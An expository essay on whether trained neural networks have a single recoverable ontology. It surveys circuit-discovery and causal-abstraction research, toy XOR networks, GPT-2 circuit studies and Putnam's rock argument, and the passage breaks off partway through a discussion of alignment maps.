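# Whether a trained neural network has a unique ontology to be recovered

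## What would it mean for a trained network to have one ontology?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Engineers choose the function's overall shape, and an automatic training procedure then changes the weights little by little until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down which concepts the finished function should use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

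Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained network's internal workings to find out how it works, and they often speak of the concepts a network "really" uses. A network's ontology is the set of concepts or variables it uses to represent its inputs and compute its outputs. The term comes from the branch of philosophy that asks what kinds of thing exist. A trained network might have exactly one ontology, several equally good ones, or none until an observer with some purpose picks one. Researchers who hope to catch deception by inspecting a model's internals need to know which is true, because a second, equally careful inspection might lead them to a different conclusion.

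### Layers, features and circuits

Most networks compute in layers of units called neurons. A neuron typically takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, applies a simple nonlinear function to it and passes the result on. The numbers that a layer produces for one input are its activations. A layer of 500 neurons produces 500 activations, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional activation space.

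A decomposition divides activations or weights into parts and assigns each part its own meaning or role. Neurons work badly as these parts, although they are the obvious choice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews the evidence that single neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, parts of the internal state that each stand for one property of the input, and do not expect a feature to line up with a neuron. The usual explanation for the mismatch is superposition, in which a network can hold more features than it has neurons because each feature occupies a combination of neurons (*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, 2025).

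The linear representation hypothesis adds a claim about the form of those combinations. It holds that networks encode concepts as directions, or linear subspaces, of activation space, and in the version that *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) gives, the directions lie nearly at right angles to one another. Sparse autoencoders turn the idea into a method. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum,

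x ≈ c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₘfₘ,

where the f's are directions from a learned dictionary and nearly all the c's are zero for any one input. The dictionary can have many more entries than the layer has neurons. Researchers then look at the inputs on which an entry is active and give it a name.

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections said to produce a given behaviour. Researchers test such claims by intervening, which means overwriting some activations in the middle of a computation and observing the output. In an interchange intervention, the new values come from a run on a different input. Suppose a proposed algorithm has a variable for "this sentence is negative", and four particular neurons are thought to hold it. Researchers run the network on a negative sentence, copy the four values into a run on a positive sentence, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm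 predicts. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output. The alignment map is the function that translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables.

### Inside the network or out in the world

Interpretability papers use the word "feature" both for things inside a network and for things in its input. A philosopher's essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples from two founding papers. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that weights connect features, which puts features inside the network, but the same paper mentions "dog related features", which belong to the picture. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for things like the colour red or a dog's snout, but elsewhere identified features with directions in activation space.

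Philosophers of mind commonly distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal part that does the representing, from its content, the property it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that this distinction separates research into which contents a model has learned to represent from research into which internal structures carry them.

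The question of uniqueness divides in the same way. Two researchers might agree that a network represents dogs but disagree about which direction represents them. Or they might agree on the direction but disagree about whether it represents dogs or fluffy-looking things. Either disagreement could have a single right answer even if the other has none.

A network's ontology is also distinct from the world's. A classifier that separates huskies from wolves by the snow in the background has a variable for snow and may have none for wolves. The phrase "ground truth" blurs this distinction because different communities use it differently. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that causal representation learning, a neighbouring field, starts by assuming that true hidden factors generated the data. Those factors belong to the world, whereas "ground-truth features" in interpretability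 papers are usually something in the network. A network's ontology could match the world's factors closely, or it could be definite and match nothing outside the network.

### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is a function of two bits, a and b, whose output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One can describe it as "a or b, and not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". The two descriptions give identical outputs but use different intermediate concepts.

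| a | b | a or b | both | a without b | b without a | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a network computes this function. Which description does it use?

For some networks the question has a clear answer. For example, two networks can both compute the XOR of binary inputs a and b but have different hidden layers. The first, the sum network, has hidden neurons max(0, a + b) and max(0, a + b − 1), and outputs the first minus twice the second. Its first neuron is above zero exactly when a or b is 1, and its second exactly when both are. The other, the difference network, has hidden neurons max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), and outputs their sum. In the sum network, the inputs 01 and 10 produce the same hidden activations, so nothing in that layer could represent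 "a without b". The difference network's hidden layer could not represent "a or b", because its activations are the same for 00 and 11.

The two networks also behave differently on inputs other than 0 and 1. When a and b are both one half, the sum network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0.

A third network can contain both pairs of hidden neurons and output the average of the two results. It gives the same outputs as the other two networks on the four ordinary inputs. But copying the values of the sum pair from a run on 10 into a run on 00 gives an output of one half, which neither short description predicts. One can reasonably reply that the network uses both pairs, and a longer description with all four intermediate concepts does predict every such swap. So redundancy alone does not refute the idea of a single ontology, since the correct ontology may just be larger than hoped.

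Trained networks are less tidy than these. Often the four inputs map to four different points in a hidden layer, so all the intermediate concepts in the table can be recovered from the activations, and the later layers mix them in ways that match no textbook formula exactly. In such cases, the answer depends on which alignment maps and tests a researcher accepts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on exclusive-or and found one where two candidate algorithms both reached perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, each in more than one place in the network. In another of their networks, "a or b, and not both" fitted perfectly, with "not both" in one first-layer neuron and "a or b" in either of the other two.

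The definition of an ontology does not guarantee an answer in such cases. The positions described below differ on whether the tests are too weak to find the answer or there is nothing further to find.

### How unique is unique?

"One ontology" can mean several things, and people who seem to disagree about it are sometimes asking for different grades of uniqueness.

The claim that a trained network has one ontology should mean that its set of concepts is unique up to relabelling. Requiring identical labels would be too strict, since researchers can reorder the neurons of a layer, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Joshi and colleagues describe the usual standard, in which two answers count as the same if they differ only in the order and scale of their components. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise counts a set of features as fully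 recovered "up to index reordering and zero padding". In the exclusive-or networks, flipping the labels on the same two neurons turns "a or b, and not both" into "not (both, or neither)", which should not count as a different ontology.

Uniqueness up to invertible translation is looser, and it is less clear that the looseness is harmless. An autoencoder's encoder turns an input into a code, its decoder reconstructs the input from that code, and its reconstruction score measures how well the reconstruction matches the original. Joshi and colleagues note that if you apply any invertible transformation to the code and have the decoder undo it first, the score stays exactly the same. One solution might then have a coordinate for speech and another for music, while an equally good solution blends speech and music in every coordinate. Both hold the same information, but only the first has a coordinate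 that a researcher can label "music". Sparsity penalties are used partly to break such ties, but they do so only under further assumptions.

Two ontologies that translate perfectly into each other on one task can stop being equivalent on another. Suppose two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that sum to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a magic square, this is noughts and crosses, because the winning triples are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals. A player who thinks in sums can therefore play against one who thinks in lines. But if the target changes to 16, the player who thinks in sums can adjust at once, while the other has no simple rule to follow.

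Another possibility is one correct set of concepts at each grain, where grain is how finely a decomposition divides things. "Dog" and a list of forty breeds are different sets of concepts, but they fit together if every breed falls under "dog". Someone who accepts this can still believe in a single ontology, which would be the whole hierarchy.

The next possibility is several sets that do not fit into one hierarchy, though they may still be compatible. Méloux and colleagues allow that explanations can coexist without conflict when they answer different questions or simplify at different levels. They reserve "incompatible" for explanations with the same goal and the same kind of simplification that posit different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places. They mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities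 but make identical predictions. Physicists accept both. Whether interpretability researchers could do the same depends on what they want an explanation for.

### Four positions

Interpretability papers usually assume that a network has one privileged decomposition. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) describe their target as "unknown, ground truth network features". *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) assumes a fixed number of "ground-truth features" at a given layer, each with its own vector. Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a network "at its joints". Méloux and colleagues list papers that set out to discover "the circuit" for a task, as though there could be only one.

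Wording is weak evidence of belief, and some of this is only a modelling device. *Sparse but Wrong* builds toy data with known features because nobody knows the true features of a real language model. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports, though they grant that verbs such as "encodes" may be a matter of convention. Still, the assumption affects how researchers work. Williams and colleagues observe that when sparse autoencoders of different sizes return different features, researchers tend to treat this as a defect to fix, which makes sense only if there is one right list. It is also not obvious what the right list would be. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) criticises researchers for estimating how far they are from a "complete" set of features without saying precisely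 what would make a set complete.

The best argument for a privileged decomposition is that a network is a finite object whose every weight can be inspected. If two descriptions predict different results for an intervention, someone can run the intervention and check. This is how the sum network was distinguished from the difference network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, criticizes this outlook as a type of scientific realism in search of the "one true" algorithm. But realism does not require uniqueness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, want explanations that are "ontic", or roughly, about what is actually there in the network, and several different explanations of the same network might meet that demand.

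A second view is that a network has many good descriptions, and that real structure in the network limits which ones. Philosophically, this view draws mainly on Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, a regularity that allows a description shorter than a full listing of the data. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators on the study of language in humans and machines, treats grammatical structure in networks as real in this sense, even if no dedicated circuit corresponds to it. The reply also questions how cleanly mechanistic work will ever settle which algorithms are "the real ones". Joshi and colleagues reach a related view from mathematics. They argue that the evidence fixes a class of equivalent representations, and that we can know the structure the whole class shares, much as Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same geometry.

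Williams and colleagues defend explanatory pluralism, the view that different explanations of one system can each be correct for different aims, so they reject what they call the One True Decomposition. A researcher trying to control a network's outputs may need to decompose it differently from one trying to understand how it generalises. Causal facts still constrain the decomposition, and a bad one will fail when somebody intervenes on the network.

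Others think there is no fact about which ontology a network has beyond which descriptions of it are useful. The American pragmatists William James and John Dewey held that two theories with the same practical consequences do not differ in any way that matters. Outright versions of this view are rare in the interpretability literature, but milder ones are common. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adopts a "pragmatic stance" that treats explanations as simplified models for prediction and control. It also cites the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that one can accept a theory as fitting the observations without believing what it implies about unobservable things. His position is agnostic about a true ontology, which is weaker than denying that one exists.

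Pluralists and pragmatists can sound alike, but they differ over the sum network. A pluralist can say that "a without b, or b without a" is a false account of its hidden layer, whatever the account is for. A pragmatist, who thinks accounts can be judged only by their usefulness, can say only that this one predicts the interventions badly.

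## Do interpretability's own tests single out one explanation?

If only one explanation of a network passed the tests researchers already use, the dispute between these positions would end quickly. Méloux and colleagues trained their exclusive-or networks to check whether this happens. The networks were small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit, and many algorithms at many locations in the network, so the researchers could count the explanations that passed.

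### Two ways to find an explanation

In their terms, an explanation consists of an algorithm (what the network computes) and a location (which units compute it). Researchers can look for either one first.

Circuit-first researchers start by searching for a subset of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, then work out what each part of it computes. A circuit passes if its circuit error is zero, meaning that it gives the same output as the whole network on every input in the test set. An interpretation of the circuit passes if it is consistent. Suppose a researcher reads two units as "a or b" and "not both", and a later unit as "exactly one". The researcher can translate the two early activations into 0s and 1s and combine them with AND, or let the network run on and translate the later unit's activation. The interpretation is consistent if both methods always give the same value.

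In algorithm-first work, researchers begin with a candidate algorithm, such as "a or b, and not both", and look for units that could hold its variables. To test the match, they run the network on one input, the base, and replace the values of those units with the values they take on another input, the source. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that turn out as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues computed it for each variable over every ordered pair of inputs.

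Exclusive-or has four possible inputs, so there are sixteen pairs of base and source. With 00 as the base and 10 as the source, swapping the variable "a or b" changes it from 0 to 1 while "not both" stays at 1, so the algorithm outputs 1. The network agrees on this pair if it also outputs 1 after the corresponding swap, even though its input is still 00. A mapping from units to variables is perfect if every variable scores 1. This test is harder to pass than consistency because a swap can put the network into a state that no ordinary input produces.

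Explanations that pass the tests are incompatible, in the sense given earlier, only if they share an aim and a level. Méloux and colleagues fixed the aim by always explaining the input-output behaviour of one trained network, and fixed the level by using only one of the two strategies at a time. It is debatable whether the same algorithm in different units should count as a conflict, since a network could contain two copies of the same algorithm.

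### Exclusive-or, counted

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes exclusive-or perfectly. They deleted units and connections in every possible combination, ran what remained as a network on its own, and found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. They then gave each unit in a circuit a threshold, read activations above it as 1 and below it as 0, and recorded which logic gate resulted. Circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543, counting interpretations that differ only by swapping 0 and 1 as the same. The search skipped variables encoded jointly by several units, so the total is, if anything, too low.

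The researchers tried only two candidate algorithms on this network, and both passed. Together, the two algorithms had 159 perfect mappings, even after the researchers discarded any mapping that was just a narrower version of another. They call the remaining mappings "minimal".

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit-first explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of algorithm-first explanations from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing, but the circuit search covered only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network's components, because there were too many larger ones to check. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

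Some of the surplus explanations arise because these networks have far more capacity than exclusive-or needs. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three units per layer to compute from one to six logic gates at once on the same two inputs. The number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, and after that it did not change significantly. Training longer, until the error was very low, had less effect. It modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of places where each one fitted. They also found several explanations in networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate, so the surplus can arise without training.

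### What the large numbers consist of

Méloux and colleagues break down the count of explanations for another exclusive-or network, which has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations in total. One of the sparser circuits has 24 interpretations.

In that circuit, one first-layer unit has an activation above 0.321 only for the input 00, and above −0.003 for every input except 11, so its activation falls as more of the inputs are on. The unit means "neither" if the threshold is 0.321 and "not both" if it is −0.003. The other first-layer unit follows the same pattern, and an interpretation works as long as one unit, no matter which, gets the high threshold and the other gets the low one. Twelve of the 24 interpretations are therefore mirror images of the other twelve. This choice would be unnecessary if each unit stood for roughly how many inputs are on, but that number has three possible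 values and the search allowed only two-valued variables.

Some of the other interpretations differ even less. Two of the 24 are identical except at the output unit, which computes "not A" in one and "B and not A" in the other, where A and B are the variables in the second layer. The two rules disagree only when A and B are both 0, and no input produces that combination. Researchers could use an intervention to set both to 0 and see which rule the network follows, but the consistency test involves no interventions.

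The algorithm-first search on the same network tried 56 formulas for exclusive-or, and four passed. All four use the same two first-layer concepts, "both" and "a or b", sometimes negated, and two of the four differ only in how they label the same units. None uses "a without b". For this network, the interchange test comes close to picking out one set of concepts, but it does not determine which of two units carries "a or b".

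Most of the competing explanations seem to come from loose criteria. Across the standard networks, Méloux and colleagues found an average of about 107,000 circuit interpretations per network, compared with 2.7 algorithms and about 10 minimal mappings. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the algorithm-first search worked from a fixed list of formulas. Still, tests that intervene on the network appear to remove most of the surplus, though thousands of mappings remain at width five. These searches also used simple alignment maps. A theorem discussed in the next section implies that almost any algorithm can pass if the maps are allowed to be arbitrarily complex.

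Redundancy explains part of the rest. The earlier network averages a sum pair and a difference pair. If you delete either pair, the other still gives 01 and 10 a higher output than 00 and 11. With a suitable cut-off, each pair therefore passes as a circuit on its own, even though the whole network uses both.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the sparsest circuit can decide between explanations that pass the same tests. They report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and they see no good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation because it uses one more unit. In a redundant network, the sparsest circuit will also leave out a working copy, so it will be wrong about what the network uses. For anyone who does not give up on uniqueness, Méloux and colleagues think a better remedy is to demand more of an explanation. Causal abstraction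 in its full form requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify causally whatever it omits, but interchange-intervention accuracy, as researchers currently use it, does not.

### From toy networks to language models

The exhaustive searches prove by counterexample that the tests do not guarantee a unique explanation. A particular circuit in a large model could still be the only one that passes them.

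Méloux and colleagues took one step towards scale by training a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. It had two layers of 128 units, followed by three layers of 3 units and a single output. They searched only the last, narrow part and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the wide part has even one valid circuit, the full network has at least 3,209. The reasoning is sound, but the count comes from a part about as small as the exclusive-or networks. They accept that small networks on toy tasks differ drastically from language models, and say that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should show why. That seems fair, though scale could push either way, since a large model offers many more possible circuits but also has many more tasks to fit into its units.

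Researchers studying language models work with larger parts than single neurons. These models are transformers, and their layers contain blocks of ordinary neurons and attention heads, which move information between words. Each component can use the outputs of earlier components, and researchers call each such link an edge. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, has 32,491 edges. A circuit is a subset of these edges. Researchers test a circuit by disabling all the other edges, either by setting the values they carry to zero or by replacing them with values from a corrupted input. A common test task is indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna".

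Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a model as large as GPT-2 small, so search methods score each edge by how much disabling it changes the output and keep the edges that matter most. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran such searches on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. When they randomly resampled the dataset, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561, where overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Changing the search settings could produce a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.071. Some of this variation comes from the model, since an edge's importance varied from input to input even when they calculated edge effects exactly, with a standard deviation of around half its mean. But they caution that unstable results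 do not prove there are many right answers, because more data or better estimates might make the results stable.

### Seven defensible choices

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such variation would matter to an auditor. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document a system's general logic, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible statements. The study used GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task and varied seven things: the objective used to score edges, the method of disabling them, the corrupted inputs, the performance metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale preregistered the plan.

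Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how many components were involved. Two statements picked at random differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to many components, mostly in early layers. The second most common (28.5%) attributed it to a few components, mostly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

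After the performance metric, the most influential choice, was standardised, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. Much of the disagreement came from comparing large circuits with small ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by which layers they included, the figure fell to 27.1%. The circuits varied less than random sets of the same number of edges, so the searches do detect something about the model.

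Mahale also argues that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism, because they did not tend to get the same examples right. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.015, on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is perfect. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits got about 51% of examples right, roughly what guessing between the two names would achieve. Circuits that can't do the task are not rival explanations of how the model does it. The largest circuits did much better and all produced the same statement, but so did random selections of that size. The study shows that the output of circuit discovery depends heavily on an analyst's settings, at least for one model and one task (a planned replication on a second model had not yet run), but it shows much less about how many mechanisms GPT-2 has.

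Better methods might reduce this kind of disagreement. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a procedure that guarantees the same circuit under limited changes to the dataset. That would deal with sampling noise but would not establish uniqueness, since a perfectly stable method could always return the same circuit even when others are equally good.

### Different circuits, same computation

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied circuits that do work. In their copying task, a model that has seen a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again should produce D. They used five public language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They searched for a circuit three times for each model and word set, which gave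 75 circuits. The search deleted edges whose removal barely changed the model's output.

The differences between the circuits are weak evidence that the models copy rare and common words in different ways. Average overlap between bands ranged from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest, and circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. But when Makou and colleagues added the edges that appeared for only one band to the edges common to all, accuracy on the other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as on the band the edges came from. In every model but the smallest, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The heads that carry out the known copying mechanism were almost all in the part common to every condition.

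Repeated searches on the same band varied just as much. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit did about as well on the other runs' data as on its own. Makou and colleagues also swapped internal states between bands, and interchange-intervention accuracy was at least 0.94 in all but the smallest model. I put less weight on that result than on the others because the swaps worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed its answer, so they reveal little about how it got there.

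To check that their methods could detect two mechanisms, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt told the model either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, disabling the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not answering from the table, and disabling the neuron blocks did the reverse. The same search found circuits for the two rules with an overlap of only 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. So the method can detect separate mechanisms, and it found none in the copying task. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

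This mostly supports the view that there is a single ontology. The circuits vary between runs, but they share a stable core that produces the behavior, and keeping the edges that most runs agree on will find it. However, stability alone is not enough, since a core might be stable because it contains parts the model uses for nearly everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components are consistent within a task, but that circuits for different tasks overlap so heavily that disabling one harms other tasks as much as its own. Circuits made of neurons are more specific to their task, but few neurons recur.

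### Looking for a second circuit on purpose

Standard circuit searches would not reveal two mechanisms even if a model had them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that these searches average scores over all the examples of a task and return one circuit, without checking whether the model handles every example in the same way.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. They set everything outside a circuit to zero, so it had to do the task alone. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, yet both reached 100% accuracy. They went on to find 20 good circuits, and the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit of three edges,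 and could still find good circuits after removing any one of the three.

Noise cannot explain this, since the two circuits are very different and both work perfectly. Chen and colleagues also distinguish their result from the "backup" heads that earlier researchers found, which are mostly inactive until someone disables the main ones. They think several distinct mechanisms coexist when the model runs normally.

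I doubt that last step because of their own results. When they disabled the first circuit and left the rest of GPT-2 running, accuracy fell to 46.2%, no better than guessing between two names. But the rest of GPT-2 included 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. If the second circuit were an independent route to the answer, it should have kept the model working. Either the 96 shared edges matter a great deal, or the other edges interfere once the first circuit is gone. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the task, which makes the result harder to interpret. And choosing a thousand edges out of 32,000 to fit a task is a kind of training, so it may find subsets that can do the task alone but don't do it in the full model. I find it hard to believe, for example, that GPT-2 normally identifies indirect objects with three edges.

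Makou and colleagues separate three possible causes of variation: an unstable search, several minimal circuits that would each suffice, and real redundancy in the model. They say that only targeted disabling of several circuits would provide evidence specific to redundancy. The scores after disabling one circuit are a first step toward that test, and they count against two independent routes. They fit better with another possibility Chen and colleagues suggest, that the computation is dense and spread over many partly redundant edges, from which a search can extract many small working subsets. Such a model could still have one correct explanation, but that explanation would be much larger than any of the circuits.

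## Can any network be read as running any algorithm?

The rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted all relied on simple alignment maps, in which a few particular neurons stand for a variable. But alignment maps don't have to be simple. If researchers can use any map, they might be able to find any algorithm in any network, and it would then make little sense to ask which one the network uses. Philosophers debated the same problem decades ago when they asked whether a rock could be said to run any algorithm.

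### A rock that runs every program

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and any input. A lamp that switches between on and off every minute is a simple example.

Suppose you record a rock's exact physical state, down to the molecules, once a minute for six minutes, and call the six states p1 to p6. Heat, light and vibration from outside keep changing the rock, so it never returns to exactly the same state.

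| minute | state of the rock | read as a blinking lamp | read as a traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p1 | on | red |
| 2 | p2 | off | green |
| 3 | p3 | on | amber |
| 4 | p4 | off | red |
| 5 | p5 | on | green |
| 6 | p6 | off | amber |

The rock can be read as the lamp if "on" means "in state p1, p3 or p5" and "off" means "in state p2, p4 or p6". The rock then switches between on and off every minute, as the lamp's rule requires. With other labels, the same six minutes match a traffic light, and a long enough record could be labeled to match any program. John Searle made a similar claim in 1992, that the wall behind him was running a word processor under a suitable mapping.

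Putnam was arguing against the view that having a mind means running the right kind of program. If rocks run every program, that view implies that rocks have minds.

The correspondence comes entirely from the labels, and whoever assigned them already knew the lamp's sequence. The labels do not help anyone predict the seventh minute, because p7 has no label until somebody assigns one.

### What would have happened otherwise

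Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argued that Putnam's argument fails but exposes the need for a better account of what it is to implement a computation. One difficulty is that a rule such as "on leads to off" also covers situations that never arose. If someone had warmed the rock in the second minute, it would have entered a state with no label, and nothing about the rock ensures that "on" would have come next, as a real lamp's mechanism does.

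This requirement is not enough by itself. If the rock has a clock and a dial that somebody sets at the start, each combination of dial setting and time is a distinct physical state. A labeller can therefore assign a whole run of the automaton to each setting. The rule then holds for every setting, but the labels are as arbitrary as before.

Chalmers therefore treated an automaton's state as a list of separate components. On his account, a physical system implements the automaton only if it also divides into corresponding parts that affect one another in the same pattern. A program with a thousand variables needs a thousand parts with the right causal relations, and a rock is unlikely to have them.

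Not everyone accepted that unrealised possibilities should count. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gave up Putnam's full conclusion and defended a weaker one, that over a finite stretch of time every open system implements an automaton's trace, meaning the sequence of states it passes through as it runs a program. Events that never happened might seem irrelevant to whether a system has experiences, but they matter for neural networks, because researchers want to know what a network will do on inputs it has not yet received, and they can find out by running it. Zenil (2013), in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test*, defines computing as responsiveness to inputs and grades a system by how much its behaviour changes when its inputs change.

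Neural networks look like an easy case for Chalmers's approach because researchers can supply any input, overwrite any activation and record the result. If strict conditions on parts and counterfactuals can defeat the triviality argument for any system, they should defeat it for neural networks.

### Causal abstraction and the alignment map

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) formalizes these conditions using causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from other variables. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its neurons. The algorithm "a or b, and not both" is also a causal model, with a few variables that each take two values. An intervention replaces a variable's rule, in the simplest case with a constant.

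Let L be the detailed model and H the simpler one. Two functions connect them: τ translates a complete state of L into a state of H, and ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H abstracts L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i).

The definition therefore requires that intervening on the network and translating the outcome give the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it. Each intervention tests what would happen if the network were in a different state, which is how the definition captures Chalmers's requirement about counterfactuals.

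His demand about parts corresponds to a stricter version, constructive abstraction, in which each variable of H has its own non-overlapping group of neurons and the variable's value depends only on that group. Some neurons can belong to no group. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, two neurons compute max(0, a₁ − a₂) and max(0, a₂ − a₁). Both are zero when a₁ and a₂ are equal, and otherwise exactly one is positive. A variable for "these two inputs are the same" can therefore be 1 when the two activations match and 0 when they do not.

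Trained networks rarely divide so neatly, so researchers change coordinates first. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines an alignment map φ, which for each layer is a one-to-one function from the activations to an equally long list of new numbers. Separate groups of these numbers stand for the algorithm's variables. To perform an interchange intervention, researchers apply φ to the activations from the base and the source, replace the base's numbers for the variable with the source's, and use the inverse of φ to get back to ordinary activations before the rest of the network runs.

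Geiger and several co-authors had earlier developed distributed alignment search, which trains φ so that as many swaps as possible come out as the algorithm predicts. They restricted φ to rotations of the layer's activation space, which the definition does not require.

### One circuit, two sets of variables

Geiger and colleagues use a circuit small enough to check by hand to show what a freer map can do. The circuit's task, taken from psychology, is to judge whether two pairs of items have the same relation (same or different). The correct answer is "yes" for two identical diamonds followed by two identical faces, and also for two different shapes followed by two different faces. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, but pigeons have not succeeded at it.

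With bits for items, "same" is the function XNOR, which is 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The pairwise circuit takes four bits, A₁ to A₄, and computes

B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂), B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄), C = XNOR(B₁, B₂).

In the copying circuit, D₁ is also XNOR(A₁, A₂), but D₂ computes the whole answer directly from all four bits, and the output C just copies D₂.

| first pair | second pair | B₁ | B₂ | D₁ | D₂ | C |
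|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| same | different | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| different | same | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| different | different | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In every row B₂ equals XNOR(D₁, D₂), so you can work out the state of either circuit from the state of the other. Geiger and colleagues call such a one-to-one recoding a translation, and they cite a theorem that interventions always carry over too. But an intervention that is simple in one circuit can be complicated in the other. If you hold B₁ at 0 in the pairwise circuit, C is 1 exactly when B₂ is 0, which happens when A₃ and A₄ differ. To get the same effect in the copying circuit, you have to hold D₁ at 0 and also change D₂'s rule to "1 when A₃ and A₄ differ".

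The two circuits have the same ontology if the standard is uniqueness up to invertible translation, but they can be distinguished by ordinary swaps. Changing B₁ always flips the pairwise circuit's answer, while changing D₁ has no effect on the copying circuit's answer, which depends only on D₂. The copying circuit also has no component that represents whether the second pair matches.

An alignment map can hide these differences. For example, when the first pair of an input to the copying circuit differs and the second pair matches, D₁ and D₂ are both 0. Let φ convert (D₁, D₂) into (D₁, XNOR(D₁, D₂)), which the researcher labels (B₁, B₂) and which here is (0, 1). Swapping in B₁ = 1 from another input gives (1, 1). The inverse of φ turns this into D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 1, and the circuit outputs 1, as the pairwise algorithm predicts. Every other swap also matches the algorithm's prediction, so interchange-intervention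 accuracy is perfect.

However, the inverse of φ combined the two judgements when it computed the new value of D₂. After the swap, the copying circuit only copied the result.

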